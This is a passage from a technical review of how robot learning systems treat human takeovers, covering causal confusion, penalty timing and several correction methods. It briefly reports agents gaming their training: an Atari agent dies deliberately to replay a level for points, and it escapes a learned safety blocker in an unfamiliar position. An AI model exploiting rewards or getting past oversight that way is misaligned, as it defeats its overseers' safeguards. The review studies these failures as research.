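They also report no sign of over-avoidance in Freeway, a game where one might expect it. The player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only by reaching the other side, so an agent that feared the road too much would stay on the pavement. An agent with a fear zone covering the five steps before each collision learned to cross, while an agent without the fear model never scored in the same training time.

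The doorway would be a harder case for this method. The program trains the fear model on equal numbers of dangerous and safe examples, however rare the dangerous ones are. For a state s, the ideal estimate is then

F(s) = d(s) / (d(s) + g(s))

where d(s) is the state's share of the dangerous examples and g(s) is its share of the safe ones. Suppose the robot makes 100 runs of 40 steps each and hits the shelf in two of them. With a zone of 20 steps, each step in the doorway makes up 5 percent of the dangerous examples and about 2.5 percent of the safe ones. F is therefore about 0.67, although only 2 percent of the runs end in a collision.

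Good and bad runs look the same until the bad turn begins at step 31, so the robot would receive this penalty in good runs too, from step 20 to step 30. With λ = 0.5, the value that Lipton and colleagues used for Freeway, the penalty would total about 3.7 over those 11 steps. If the goal is worth 1, the robot would stay in the room. In Freeway the cars are visible, so the moments before a collision look different from the moments before a safe crossing, which may be why the chicken crossed the road.

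Lipton and colleagues explicitly assume that the best policy rarely enters the danger zone. They prove that the penalty lowers the average reward per step by at most λε, where ε is the share of time the best policy spends in that zone, so the loss is small if the assumption holds. At the doorway, the best driver spends about half of the 40 steps in the danger zone, so with λ = 0.5 the limit is 0.25 per step. The robot can earn at most 1 over the 40 steps, or 0.025 per step, so the guarantee would hold even if the robot lost all of its reward.

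### People watching Atari games

In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), two of the researchers watched an agent play Atari games for about four and a half hours and blocked every action that would have caused a catastrophe. The agent received a penalty for each blocked action. A network trained on the researchers' decisions, the *blocker*, then took over the supervision.

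In Space Invaders, the catastrophe was the agent shooting its own defensive barriers. The player starts at the left edge of the screen, next to the left barrier. After the overseer blocked shots at this barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it, and for many episodes it never went under the middle or right barriers. The overseers needed examples of shots at those barriers too. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for them would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes at the centre or right of the screen. The agent later played well without shooting the barriers.

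Of the cases with human supervisors, this one most resembles the doorway. The space under a barrier is harmless if the agent doesn't fire, yet the agent avoided the space as well as the shot. But the overseers blocked the harmful action when the agent chose it, rather than stepping in early, so if blame caused the avoidance, it must have spread from an action to a position. The agent could also shoot at the invaders from the left edge, so its task probably didn't require the places it avoided.

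The agent may have stayed on the left for a simpler reason, mainly because it started there and was still choosing most of its actions at random. Under the published settings, all of its actions were random for the first 25,000 steps, and the random share then fell slowly to 1 percent by step 1,250,000. Saunders and colleagues put the fastest possible human supervision at a tenth of a second per observation. At that speed, the overseers could have watched at most about 162,000 steps, by which point about 89 percent of the agent's choices would still have been random. This explanation assumes that the schedule applied while the overseers were watching. The paper describes the behaviour in a short passage of its appendix and gives no counts, so the cause remains uncertain.

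In Pong, the overseers blocked the paddle from a zone at the bottom of the screen. The zone is harmless in the ordinary game, and the researchers chose it as a simple test. The agent learned to avoid it, eventually trying to enter only about once in 80 episodes. It still mastered the game, which can be played well without entering the zone.

The Pong agent also kept forgetting what it had learned. During training, its probability of making a forbidden move kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3, long after it had mastered the game. When Saunders and colleagues switched off further training and made the agent always take its preferred action, it never tried to enter the zone. An agent that had learned to avoid a doorway might also start using it again if training continued. That would help if the supervisor had relaxed by then, but a supervisor who was still nervous would soon teach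 it to avoid the doorway again.

In Road Runner, the agent learned a different kind of degenerate policy. It was not supposed to lose a life on the first level, but dying at the right moment let it replay part of that level and score more points. The blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to go to the top right corner of the screen and wait for the Coyote to kill it. The agent avoided a takeover there because the blocker failed to intervene, probably because it had never encountered the agent in that position. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the retrained blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

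The blocker stops an action when its estimate of danger exceeds a threshold. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions, and raising it until the agent can learn the game. This implies that blocking too many harmless actions can prevent learning, but the paper gives no results for the low thresholds.

### Real robots with human supervisors

Spencer and colleagues trained a physical one-tenth-scale car with a human supervisor, using a training rule with a long blame window. The car took the sharp right turn and did not keep unusually far from the walls, which is some evidence that a long blame window does not easily make policies overcautious. Its average distance from the nearest obstacle was 0.40 metres, compared with 0.44 metres for HG-DAgger and 0.68 metres for the human driver. However, the supervisor had been told to step in as consistently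 as possible, on the basis of collision risk and jerky steering. A nervous supervisor might have produced a different result.

The robot arm that Luo and colleagues trained to insert a peg also learned its task from human takeovers. These successes show that penalizing the steps before a takeover doesn't always teach a policy to avoid harmless states, but they can't establish how often it does, because neither experiment varied how early the person stepped in.

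None of these studies isolates the effect of early takeovers by people. Pronovost and colleagues chose simulated supervisors partly because it is hard to control when a person intervenes. A study could instruct the same operators to take over as soon as the robot entered the doorway in one condition, and only after it had begun a bad turn in the other. The researchers would match the number of takeovers and keep the robot, the starting policy and the training rule the same, then test the retrained policies with nobody supervising. If the robot entered the doorway less often after training on early takeovers, the timing would be the likely cause.

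## Does spurious correlation explain the avoidance?

The robot may avoid the doorway because it mistakes a correlation for a cause. Takeovers happen in the doorway, so the robot treats the doorway as harmful, although the harm comes from the turn. Researchers have studied similar mistakes in imitation learning and reward learning, but their results apply only partly to takeovers. Other causes could produce the same behaviour.

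### What causes what at the doorway

Entering the doorway starts two causal chains. In one, it makes the supervisor expect a collision and therefore take over. In the other, it brings the robot to the place where it has to turn, and a bad turn causes the collision. The first chain can interrupt the second, because an early takeover prevents the turn. The robot's log records the doorway and the takeover, but not the supervisor's expectation or the turn that the takeover prevented.

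From this log, the robot can learn how often a takeover follows the doorway. Its designers need to know how often a failure would follow if nobody stepped in. The nervous supervisor stops 20 of 100 passes, of which only two would have ended in a collision, so the two probabilities are far apart:

P(takeover | doorway) = 0.20

P(failure | doorway, do(no takeover)) = 0.02

The *do* means that somebody imposes the condition, here by keeping the supervisor away from the controls. Selecting the passes that happened to have no takeover gives a different answer. The supervisor stopped both dangerous passes, so all 80 uninterrupted passes succeeded, a failure rate of 0. From the log alone, we can tell only that the failure rate without takeovers is between 0 and 20 percent, depending on how many of the 20 stopped passes would have failed. Counting every takeover as a failure gives 20 percent.

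Better records of takeovers could narrow the possible explanations for the avoidance. Gao and colleagues recommend recording what triggered each takeover, what the robot was about to do, and whether the person meant to protect something or to show how to recover.

The correlation between the doorway and takeovers is not spurious, because entering the doorway causes takeovers by making the supervisor nervous. A robot that avoids the doorway to avoid takeovers has correctly learned what causes them. The error is in the training target, which counts takeovers as failures.

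The robot can also attribute the takeovers to the wrong feature. For example, if the supervisor takes over out of worry about people in the corridor, but the robot's camera can't see them, the robot may treat the door frame as the cause. Most research on causal confusion has examined this kind of error.

### Causal confusion in imitation learning

In the best-known example, a car learns to brake by copying a human driver. Its camera captures the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Braking usually lasts for a while, so the light predicts very well whether the driver will be braking a moment later. The trained car brakes when the light is on and ignores pedestrians. When the car drives itself, the light stays off until the car brakes, so nothing triggers the car to start braking.

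De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, recreated this problem in two simple control tasks and three Atari games. They trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations, but one network in each pair also received the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small symbol on the screen. The networks with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the network with the extra information predicted the expert's actions better on held-out demonstrations but scored lower when it played.

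De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and others in a realistic video game. A policy that could see the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that could not. But when it drove, it averaged 2.94 interventions and 6.49 collisions, compared with 1.30 and 3.38 for the other policy. The results varied widely between runs, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled pairs.

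Later papers found the same problem in other forms. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies policies that copy the expert's previous action. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee while a bowl is always next to the cup, so it may locate the cup by looking for the bowl. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look to discourage policies from relying on irrelevant parts of the image. Such records might also help with takeovers, since a supervisor looking at the shelf is probably not worried about the door frame.

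### Causal confusion in learned rewards

Overcaution at the doorway is a mistake about what is good or bad, so research on learned rewards is a closer match. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict which of two robot runs was better, using preferences generated automatically from a known true reward. They trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, then compared how often each completed the task. The table shows the results with 52,326 preferences per task.

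| Simulated task | Held-out preferences predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards were accurate on runs like those in the training data and badly wrong elsewhere. In the feeding task, nearly all the runs approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon towards the back of the head nearly always brought it closer to the mouth. The network learned to reward that direction, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. In each task, the learned reward was higher for the policy trained on it than for the policy that did the task well, so the fault was in the reward, not the policy search.

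The feeding policy succeeded 97.3 percent of the time when the reward network had all the information that the preferences depended on, but only 4 percent of the time when it had no information about the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time without that information, so the robot's observations were sufficient for doing the task but not for inferring what the preferences depended on. The same may be true of a robot that can't observe what worries its supervisor.

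*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) distinguishes complete failure from competent pursuit of the wrong goal. In its example of the latter, a game always places the coin at the right-hand end, so agents may learn to run right instead of looking for the coin. An overcautious robot resembles these agents because it competently avoids takeovers.

### What applies to takeovers

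These studies show that good predictions on held-out data do not rule out causal confusion, and this applies directly to takeovers. At the sandwich station, Sa and colleagues added labels from takeovers to the training of a network that detects mistakes, and its average precision rose from 0.38 to 0.82, out of a maximum of 1. But they also took the correct answers for the test from takeovers, and they note that it measures agreement with the operator, not with an independent standard of failure. A network that had learned the nervous supervisor's habits perfectly would therefore score very well.

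The remedies from imitation learning work less well here. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs, then searched for the subset that contained the true causes, either by asking the expert what to do in selected states or by running the candidate policies and measuring their total reward. Asking the expert works for the brake light because the light doesn't influence the expert's decision to brake. At the doorway, asking the supervisor would confirm the mistake, because they would say that they would take over there. Running the policies could expose the mistake, but only if the reward measured success at the task and the supervisor did not step in.

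Hiding the misleading input isn't a good solution either. It helps the car, which drives better when it can't see the dashboard light, but the robot has to see the door frame to steer through the doorway.

The errors also tend to go in opposite directions. Tien and colleagues' policies moved toward states that the learned reward rated too highly, whereas an overcautious robot avoids a state that it rates too low. Because it stays away, it doesn't get the experience that could correct the rating, which is known as the hot stove effect.

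Causal confusion is a good description of a robot that attributes takeovers to the door frame when something it can't see caused them. It is less accurate when the supervisor is nervous about doorways, because those takeovers really do depend on the doorway.

### When takeovers leave the task open

A robot may avoid the doorway without having learned anything false about it. When many policies tie for the lowest takeover rate, training may produce one that never leaves the room, even if every takeover is justified.

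Spurious correlation is the best explanation for why the moon lander stayed off the ground. Pronovost and colleagues could restore landing by keeping the policy close to a prior policy that encoded some knowledge of the task.

They also tested whether any prior policy would work by training one on only the takeover penalty, so that it contained no separate information about the task. This policy succeeded nearly half the time, and further training with their method made no meaningful difference. Training on the penalty alone therefore fell short because it lacked information about the task, not just a reason to stay close to an earlier policy.

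The two explanations predict different values for the doorway. If the task is merely left open, entering the doorway is no worse than staying in the room, and a very small reward for reaching the goal should be enough to make the robot enter. (If the algorithm gives a bonus for unpredictable actions, the reward also has to outweigh any bonus lost in the doorway.) If the nervous supervisor stops 20 percent of entries at a penalty of 10, the reward has to be above 2.5 for entering to be worthwhile, because 0.8 × 2.5 = 0.2 × 10. Increasing the reward until the robot goes through would measure how much penalty is attributed to the doorway.

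### When blame reaches too far back

A long enough blame window can also include the doorway even when every takeover is justified and comes after the mistake. In that case, the fault lies in the training rule, not with the supervisor.

Teegavarapu and colleagues give evidence that signals from takeovers spread backwards to earlier steps. Their method gives the robot a bonus for the steps that a person drives. With a single critic, the bonus would also raise the value of the steps before the takeover, and so reinforce the actions that made the person step in. They needed a separate critic, trained only on the task reward, to keep this from making training unstable. A penalty can spread to the steps before a takeover in the same way.

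*Res-HIL* limits how far the penalty spreads by applying it only in a short window before a takeover. The last step loses 0.05, the one before it 0.03, and the one before that 0.018, while completing the task earns 10. Earlier steps lose less because it's less certain that they contributed to the takeover. At seven steps a second, the window covers less than half a second.

On an easy peg-insertion task, the full method reached 100 percent success in eight minutes. Without the penalties, it was at 92 percent after 30 minutes and still needed frequent help. Penalizing a few steps before a takeover can therefore help. But the experiment compared a short penalty window with none, so it doesn't show how long the window must be to cause avoidance.

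Sa and colleagues compared different ways of labelling failed runs, but their results don't settle the matter either. One scheme lowered the labels from the start of a failed run, and another kept them normal until the mistake and then dropped them to zero. The network fitted both about equally well, with losses of 0.0019 and 0.0020. The best scheme, with a loss of 0.0005, kept the early labels normal and then lowered them gradually. Its advantage may therefore have come from the gradual decline rather than from keeping the early labels normal. The losses also measure only how well the network fitted each scheme's labels, not how a robot trained on them would behave.

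### When the doorway really is dangerous for now

The supervisor may be right that the doorway is dangerous for the robot's current policy, even though a better policy could pass through it safely. If the penalty for a collision is 10 and the reward for reaching the goal is 1, a robot that hits the shelf in more than one pass in 11 should stay in the room for now.

People take a learner's current ability into account when they judge its actions. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain squares. Participants learned beforehand that their dog was bad, alright or good at the task, and the dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but indirect route. Participants rated each step on a scale from −50 to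 50.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating of the first step in the third round | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The same step tended to earn praise when it was an improvement and punishment when it wasn't. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state:

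A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose a robot enters the doorway half the time and otherwise stays in the room, and that staying is worth 0. If 10 of 100 passes end in a collision, entering is worth −0.10. The robot's average is then −0.05, so the advantage of entering is −0.05. If the robot improves and only 2 of 100 passes end in a collision, entering is worth 0.78, the average is 0.39 and the advantage is 0.39. Disapproving of entering would then be wrong, although it was correct before the robot improved.

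On this account, a takeover is feedback on one version of the policy and goes out of date when the policy changes. Keeping old takeovers in the training log forever amounts to treating them as permanent facts about the doorway. COACH, a learning method built by MacGlashan and colleagues, uses each piece of feedback to adjust the current policy directly instead of storing it as a fixed reward. A robot trained with COACH learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes, though the trainer was one of the researchers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended the method to learning from raw images in the game Minecraft.

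The dog experiment supports this account only indirectly. Participants rated every step, never took control, and had nothing to fear from a mistake. They also rated the more capable dogs more harshly, so a supervisor who responds to the robot's ability won't necessarily relax as it improves. The best evidence from takeovers is Teegavarapu and colleagues' finding that people take over when progress stalls, since whether it stalls depends on how well the policy is doing.

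### Tests that would tell the explanations apart

More than one of these explanations may be true at once, but they make different predictions. The table shows what should happen to the avoidance if each were the only cause. The predictions assume that the robot also receives a reward for reaching the goal, except in the column where the takeovers leave the task open.

| Change | Supervisor is needlessly nervous | Takeovers leave the task open | Blame reaches too far back | Doorway is dangerous for now |
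|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop only runs that are going wrong, after the turn begins | Ends | Continues | Continues | Ends once the turn improves |
| Penalize only the last step before a takeover | Continues | Continues | Ends | Ends once the turn improves |
| Add many safe, uninterrupted passes to the log | Weakens | Continues | Weakens | Weakens too soon, so collisions rise |
| Add a very small reward for reaching the goal | Continues | Ends | Continues | Continues |
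| Start from a policy that turns well, with the same supervisor | Continues | Can continue | Ends | Ends |

Comparing a nervous supervisor with one who waits changes both the timing of the stops and the choice of runs, because the nervous one also stops good runs, while the one who waits mostly stops runs that go wrong. In a simulator, researchers could separate the two effects by fixing the random choices in each run, finding out which runs end in a collision when nobody steps in, and then stopping exactly those runs, either in the doorway or after the turn begins. If the robot avoided the doorway only when trained on the early stops, the timing would be the cause.

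This design would also show that justified takeovers can cause avoidance. The log is the same whether or not the takeover was needed, so the robot will learn the same policy. That policy is overcautious from the start if the takeovers were needless, but if they were justified, it may be right until the turn improves.

Researchers don't appear to have run this test. Pronovost and colleagues delayed stops but never moved them before the mistake. *ROVE* moved the penalty but not the takeovers. When the penalty came at the start of the takeover instead of after the operator had adjusted to the robot, a humanoid's success at erasing a whiteboard fell from 65 to 50 percent. With 20 trials per condition, this difference of three trials could easily be chance. The paper attributes the drop to the earlier penalty mixing the operator's clumsy first movements with the recovery, rather than to earlier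 states being blamed.

In the closest experiment to adding safe passes, which comes from reward learning, Tien and colleagues repeatedly collected ten new runs from the latest policy, labelled them correctly and continued training. After 50 rounds, the learned reward still predicted preferences well, but the policy still performed badly. However, the policy's own behaviour determined which states these runs reached. A policy that avoids the doorway would produce few safe passes, so somebody would have to send the robot through. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) describes a method that chooses the starting state of each run to reveal which observations are misleading. Researchers could similarly start the robot in the doorway and let it continue without a supervisor, which would also directly measure how dangerous the doorway is.

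The lander experiments included something close to the small-reward test. Keeping the policy close to its prior policy is mathematically like rewarding actions the prior policy favours, and this was enough to make the lander land. This supports the view that the takeovers had left the task underspecified. It doesn't show the same for a nervous human supervisor, because the doorway would then carry a real penalty that a small reward could not outweigh.

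Pronovost and colleagues also varied the starting policy, but with simulated supervisors that followed fixed rules. To tell whether a supervisor is nervous or realistic, researchers would have to give the same person a robot that turns well without saying it has improved. They could then compare the rate at which takeovers decline against how often the robot fails when nobody steps in.

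## Corrections that change which steps are blamed

One way to repair a training rule is to keep learning from takeovers but move, weaken or remove the blame. Most proposed corrections are designed for a supervisor who reacts late, so they search further back in the log for the mistake. When the supervisor takes over early, this search only finds more harmless steps.

### Fading and capping the penalty

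The training program in *Res-HIL* also limits the short, fading penalty to the first two takeovers in each episode. The three penalties before a takeover add up to 0.098, so an episode can lose at most 0.196. Without the limit, ten takeovers would subtract 0.98. The limit keeps the penalties from outweighing the reward of 10 for completing the task.

Fading puts about half of the penalty on the last step before the takeover, which suits a supervisor who reacts quickly to a visible mistake. In the doorway example, a takeover at step 34 puts the whole penalty on steps 31 to 33, where the bad turn starts. But the nervous supervisor's takeover at step 22 puts it on steps 19 to 21, with the largest share on the step that enters the doorway. The cap doesn't prevent this either, because it exempts only later takeovers from the penalty, and the robot reaches the doorway early in the run.

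Under this rule, the robot still has reason to enter the doorway because the penalty is small relative to the reward for reaching the goal. If a takeover ends the run, the robot should enter unless the supervisor stops more than 10/10.098, or about 99 percent, of entries. With the method's discount of 0.97 and seven steps a second, a goal ten seconds away is worth about 1.2, which lowers this break-even rate only to about 92 percent. In the earlier example, with a reward of 1 and a penalty of 10, it was 9 percent.

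The researchers didn't compare a fading penalty with a flat one. Training the policy to copy the operator's corrections mattered more than the penalties did. Without it, success on the easy peg task fell from 100 to 20 percent. The operators stepped in only when the robot's motion seemed likely to cause failure or damage, so the study provides no evidence about nervous takeovers.

### Blaming only the steps where progress falls

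*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the robot's progress to decide which steps to blame. It addresses the opposite of the doorway error. When a run succeeds after an operator rescues it, the critic passes the reward back to the robot's earlier mistake, which then looks like a good move.

The PACT method starts with a network that estimates how much of the task the robot has completed, from 0 to 1. The network learns from 20 successful demonstrations, on the assumption that progress rises evenly during each one. After an episode with a takeover, the program searches the robot's earlier steps for a place where the estimate falls by more than 0.045 within four steps. The blamed stretch starts there and ends when the estimate begins to rise steadily again, or at the takeover if it never does.

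For each step t in this stretch, the program lowers the critic's target by ω(t)A, where

A = max(Q(s, robot's action) − Q(s, human's action), 0)

Here s is the state in which the human took over, so the correction applies only if the critic assigns a higher value to the robot's action than to the human's. The weight ω(t) grows from about 0.05 at the start of the stretch to 1 at its end, since the earliest steps are the least likely to have caused the takeover.

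On five tasks with a real robot arm, PACT succeeded 82.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 58.0 percent for HIL-SERL, an established method that trains on human corrections without this adjustment. But PACT overcorrected the value estimates on the blamed stretches. HIL-SERL's estimates there were 0.02 to 0.11 above the returns the robot actually earned, while PACT's were 0.04 to 0.15 below them.

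PACT assumes that a takeover follows a mistake, but it should handle the nervous supervisor better than a fixed window does. A robot driving into the doorway progresses just as it did in the demonstrations, so the program finds no steps to blame. If the supervisor then drives straight on, the two actions are nearly the same and A is close to 0. The method is less reliable when progress doesn't rise steadily. If the robot has to back up to align with the doorway, the program could classify this as a mistake.

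Another part of PACT could do harm after a needless takeover. A separate loss pulls the policy towards the human's action and pushes it away from the robot's. If the supervisor does exactly what the robot was about to do, both parts of the loss refer to the same action, and it becomes

d² + 1/(d² + ε)

where d is the distance between the policy's action and the shared one, and ε is a small constant. This is smallest when d is about 1, on a scale where each component of an action runs from −1 to 1. So the loss pushes the policy away from the right action just when the supervisor has confirmed it. Other parts of the training objective pull the policy back, so the net effect may be small.

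### Leaving doubtful steps out

A rule can also exclude the steps that are hard to judge. Sa and colleagues do this when they train a network to detect mistakes at their sandwich station. They label video frames as bad from 1.5 seconds before each takeover until three seconds after it begins. They leave out the frames between 5 and 1.5 seconds before the takeover, because the robot may already have been going wrong. Earlier frames count as good unless another takeover is close.

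The exclusion doesn't apply to the network's second output, a smooth estimate of progress. During the 3.5 seconds that the detector ignores, the target for this estimate falls gradually to a fifth of its normal value, so the doubtful frames still get some of the blame.

Adding labels from takeovers to the hand-marked mistakes raised the share of takeovers for which the detector sounded an alarm before the operator stepped in from 35 to 95 percent. Both versions raised false alarms on 5 percent of frames. Sa and colleagues then used the network to weight each frame when they retrained the robot's policy. The robot completed 17 of 20 sandwiches, compared with 14 of 20 when they used only the takeover flag, a difference that could easily be chance.

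Neither the 1.5-second shift nor a shift in the other direction helps after an early takeover, because the mistake the supervisor feared never happened and has no frames to label. The damage depends on how the policy uses the labels. In one of the two versions that Sa and colleagues tested, frames the detector labels as bad get a weight of zero, while frames under human control get a weight of 9. The policy then learns nothing from the robot's approach to the doorway but still learns to copy the supervisor's drive through it.

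In episodes with takeovers, *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs from Sparse Episode* (2026) assigns a success or failure label only to the robot's steps after the last takeover, on the grounds that only the outcome of those steps depends on the current policy alone. The policy still learns to imitate the human's actions, but the robot's earlier steps get neither credit nor blame for the outcome.

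The table applies these rules to the doorway, assuming that the supervisor takes over once and drives the robot past the shelf.

| Rule | Nervous supervisor takes over at step 22 | Patient supervisor takes over at step 34 |
|---|---|---|
| *Res-HIL* | Penalizes steps 19–21 | Penalizes steps 31–33 |
| PACT | Blames no steps if estimated progress keeps rising | Blames the part of the turn where estimated progress falls |
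| Detector by Sa and colleagues | Marks steps 7–21 as bad, ignores steps 1–6 | Marks steps 19–33 as bad, ignores steps 1–18 |
| *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting* | Gives steps 1–21 no outcome label | Gives steps 1–33 no outcome label |

If takeovers get no outcome label, neither supervisor's takeovers lower the doorway's value, but the doorway can look too safe. Suppose the robot would hit the shelf in 10 of 100 passes, and a supervisor stops exactly those 10. The other 90 all succeed, so a critic that learned only from labelled passes would value entering at 1. With a penalty of 10 for a collision, the true value is −0.10, so the robot should still stay out, but it would go in.

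### Comparing segments with and without a takeover

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* tackles late takeovers by asking the supervisor how late they were. People are bad at giving exact delays, so the method, LfDI, uses four coarse levels:

1. The robot has made a minor mistake.
2. It has made a serious mistake, such as one that would lead to a crash within ten steps.
3. It will fail unless somebody acts immediately.
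4. It has already crashed, or the supervisor can't prevent the failure.

The program then compares pairs of segments from the log, one that ended in a takeover and one that did not. If the supervisor was at least as tolerant of errors during the first segment as during the second, the first should have the higher total cost. Training adjusts a learned cost for each step to fit these comparisons. If Cᵢ and Cⱼ are the summed costs of the two segments, the model gives the first a probability of being worse of

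exp(Cᵢ) / (exp(Cᵢ) + exp(Cⱼ))

Training depends only on the difference between the two segments' summed costs. Suppose one segment contains the doorway and a bad turn, and the other contains the doorway and a good turn. The doorway's cost cancels out, so training has to assign a higher cost to the bad turn than to the good one. A rule that marks every step in a window as bad can't separate the doorway from the bad turn.

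The comparisons work less well for the nervous supervisor, whose takeovers come before any bad turn. The doorway's cost still cancels out when the other segment passes safely through it. But if the other segment comes from the open corridor, training can fit the takeover by giving the doorway a high cost. The four levels don't help, because even the lowest is for a mistake. A fifth level for "no mistake yet" would let the program drop such comparisons. Supervisors could probably use it honestly, since someone who feared a bad turn usually knows whether it had begun.

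To keep the costs realistic, LfDI also adds random noise to the human's actions and trains the cost of each altered action to equal the size of the noise. Without this step, nearly every simulated highway run failed. The policy learns to copy the human's actions where it has them and to keep its cost low everywhere else. If the cost term has too much weight, the policy becomes overly cautious.

### When bad labels make a policy reckless

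The researchers also tried the fixed window from Spencer and colleagues' Expert Intervention Learning method. Marking all 30 steps before a takeover as bad worked poorly, and so did marking every step outside the bad window as good. They concluded that the 30 steps contain both good and bad driving. They reported no figures for these trials. For the main comparison, they used a version that counts a step as good only if it lies outside the 30-step window.

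In the highway test, a person supervised a simulated car that had to drive as far as possible in heavy traffic. A run ended early if the car crashed or left the road. Distances and speeds are in the simulator's own units.

| Method | Distance | Runs that ended early | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 927.7 | 34% | 2.23 |
| HG-DAgger | 509.5 | 85% | 2.34 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 129.7 | 100% | 2.77 |

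Expert Intervention Learning produced the fastest car, but every run ended early. The paper attributes this to late takeovers, which left bad driving among the steps labelled good and so made the learned costs too low. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the result didn't carry over to the other roads. At a simulated roundabout, the method failed less often than HG-DAgger (30 percent of runs against 36) and completed the task equally often.

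The delay levels account for part of LfDI's lead. The researchers had asked the supervisor to aim for a certain delay. When they used this target as the label instead of the delay the supervisor reported afterwards, the distance fell from about 928 to 706. LfDI also learned from extra runs that nobody supervised. Without them, it still covered 833, but half of the runs ended early.

Telling supervisors to wait before taking over would reduce the blame placed on the doorway, but late corrections mostly teach a policy to recover, and they can lower its performance. In a test with a simulated humanoid, the researchers trained HG-DAgger on equal amounts of correction data with different delays. Its average reward was 4,165 with short delays and 3,343 with long ones.

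The timing test in *ROVE* is another example of an error that makes steps look too good. The humanoid receives a reward of −1 at every step, and the training program subtracts another 500 when the operator has finished adjusting to the robot and begins the recovery. Suppose the adjustment takes 30 steps and the recovery another 100. The operator's first, clumsy movements then have a return of about −630. If the penalty comes at the start of the takeover instead, the movements just after it have a return of about −130, almost as good as the recovery.

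The critic makes this worse because it is designed to give more weight to outcomes above its current estimate than to those below it, so that it learns from the best recoveries in the data. If hesitant movements have labels that are too good, the critic spreads those labels too. This may be why success at the whiteboard fell from 65 to 50 percent when the penalty moved, though the drop could be chance.

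ROVE's own rule also depends on late takeovers. In the toaster task, operators mostly stepped in after the robot had made three to five failed attempts to insert the bread. The rule doesn't discount later rewards, so an early takeover would pass the full penalty of 500 back to every harmless step before it.

### Modelling what the supervisor expects

None of these rules considers what the supervisor thought the robot was about to do. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, build this into their method. They assume that people step in when their own action seems much better than the one they expect from the robot. The probability of a takeover in state s is

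Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c)

where a is the action the person would take and a′ is the action they expect from the robot. The number c represents the effort of stepping in. The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability.

Suppose the right action in the doorway is worth 1, a bad one is worth −10, and c is 2. A supervisor who expects the right action sees no gain from stepping in, so the probability of a takeover is Φ(−2), or about 2 percent. A supervisor who thinks the bad action has a 20 percent chance expects a value of −1.2, so the probability rises to Φ(0.2), or about 58 percent, although the robot is the same in both cases.

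MILE trains two networks together, one for the policy and one for the supervisor's expectations. The second network can therefore account for the takeovers in the doorway if it predicts that the supervisor expects the robot to act badly, so entering need not be marked as a mistake. MILE has no value function to pass blame back to earlier steps. It also counts the absence of a takeover as approval, so the robot's walk across the room is recorded as good behaviour.

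In a test with a real robot arm, the policy had to push an eight-sided block through a matching hole. It reached 80 percent success after four rounds of training, with three supervised runs in each. In a separate study with ten participants, the model predicted their takeovers better than either an ordinary neural network or a baseline that always predicted no takeover.

This is the only one of the methods designed for takeovers based on a forecast, but it hasn't been tested with a nervous supervisor. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people know what the robot will do. The simulated supervisors formed their expectations from 100 recorded runs of the robot, and the participants watched three runs before they started. The model also considers only the current state. The nervous supervisor expects the robot to go straight in the doorway and turn badly a second later, but the model can represent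 this only as a bad action in the doorway. An emergency stop would also give the policy no human action to learn from.

In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also predict takeovers but don't try to explain them. Their system, WHIRL, trains a network to estimate the probability that the operator will take over at the next step. The policy gets a lower score for actions that make a takeover likely, but the prediction never enters the critic's targets, so the critic can't carry it back to earlier steps. Yin and colleagues argue, but didn't test, that using the prediction as a reward could lead to "over-conservative regimes that avoid even free-space approach states".

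WHIRL would still discourage the step that enters the doorway. The two weights on the prediction are both 0.4, so even a takeover predicted with certainty lowers an action's score by at most 0.16. For a supervisor who stops 20 percent of entries, the reduction is about 0.03. This is small compared with the method's reward of 10 for success, so the robot should still go in.

On five tasks with a robot hand, WHIRL's success rate was 17 to 30 percentage points higher than that of a similar method without the predictions. This gain came from the whole method, which predicts rewards and the robot's next state as well as takeovers. When Yin and colleagues switched off only the penalty for likely takeovers, the need for human help fell more slowly, but they don't report success rates for that version. A single operator supervised all the training and was not allowed to step in pre-emptively. The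 network learns that operator's habits, and Yin and colleagues warn that a more cautious operator might require new settings.

### Learning the spread of outcomes

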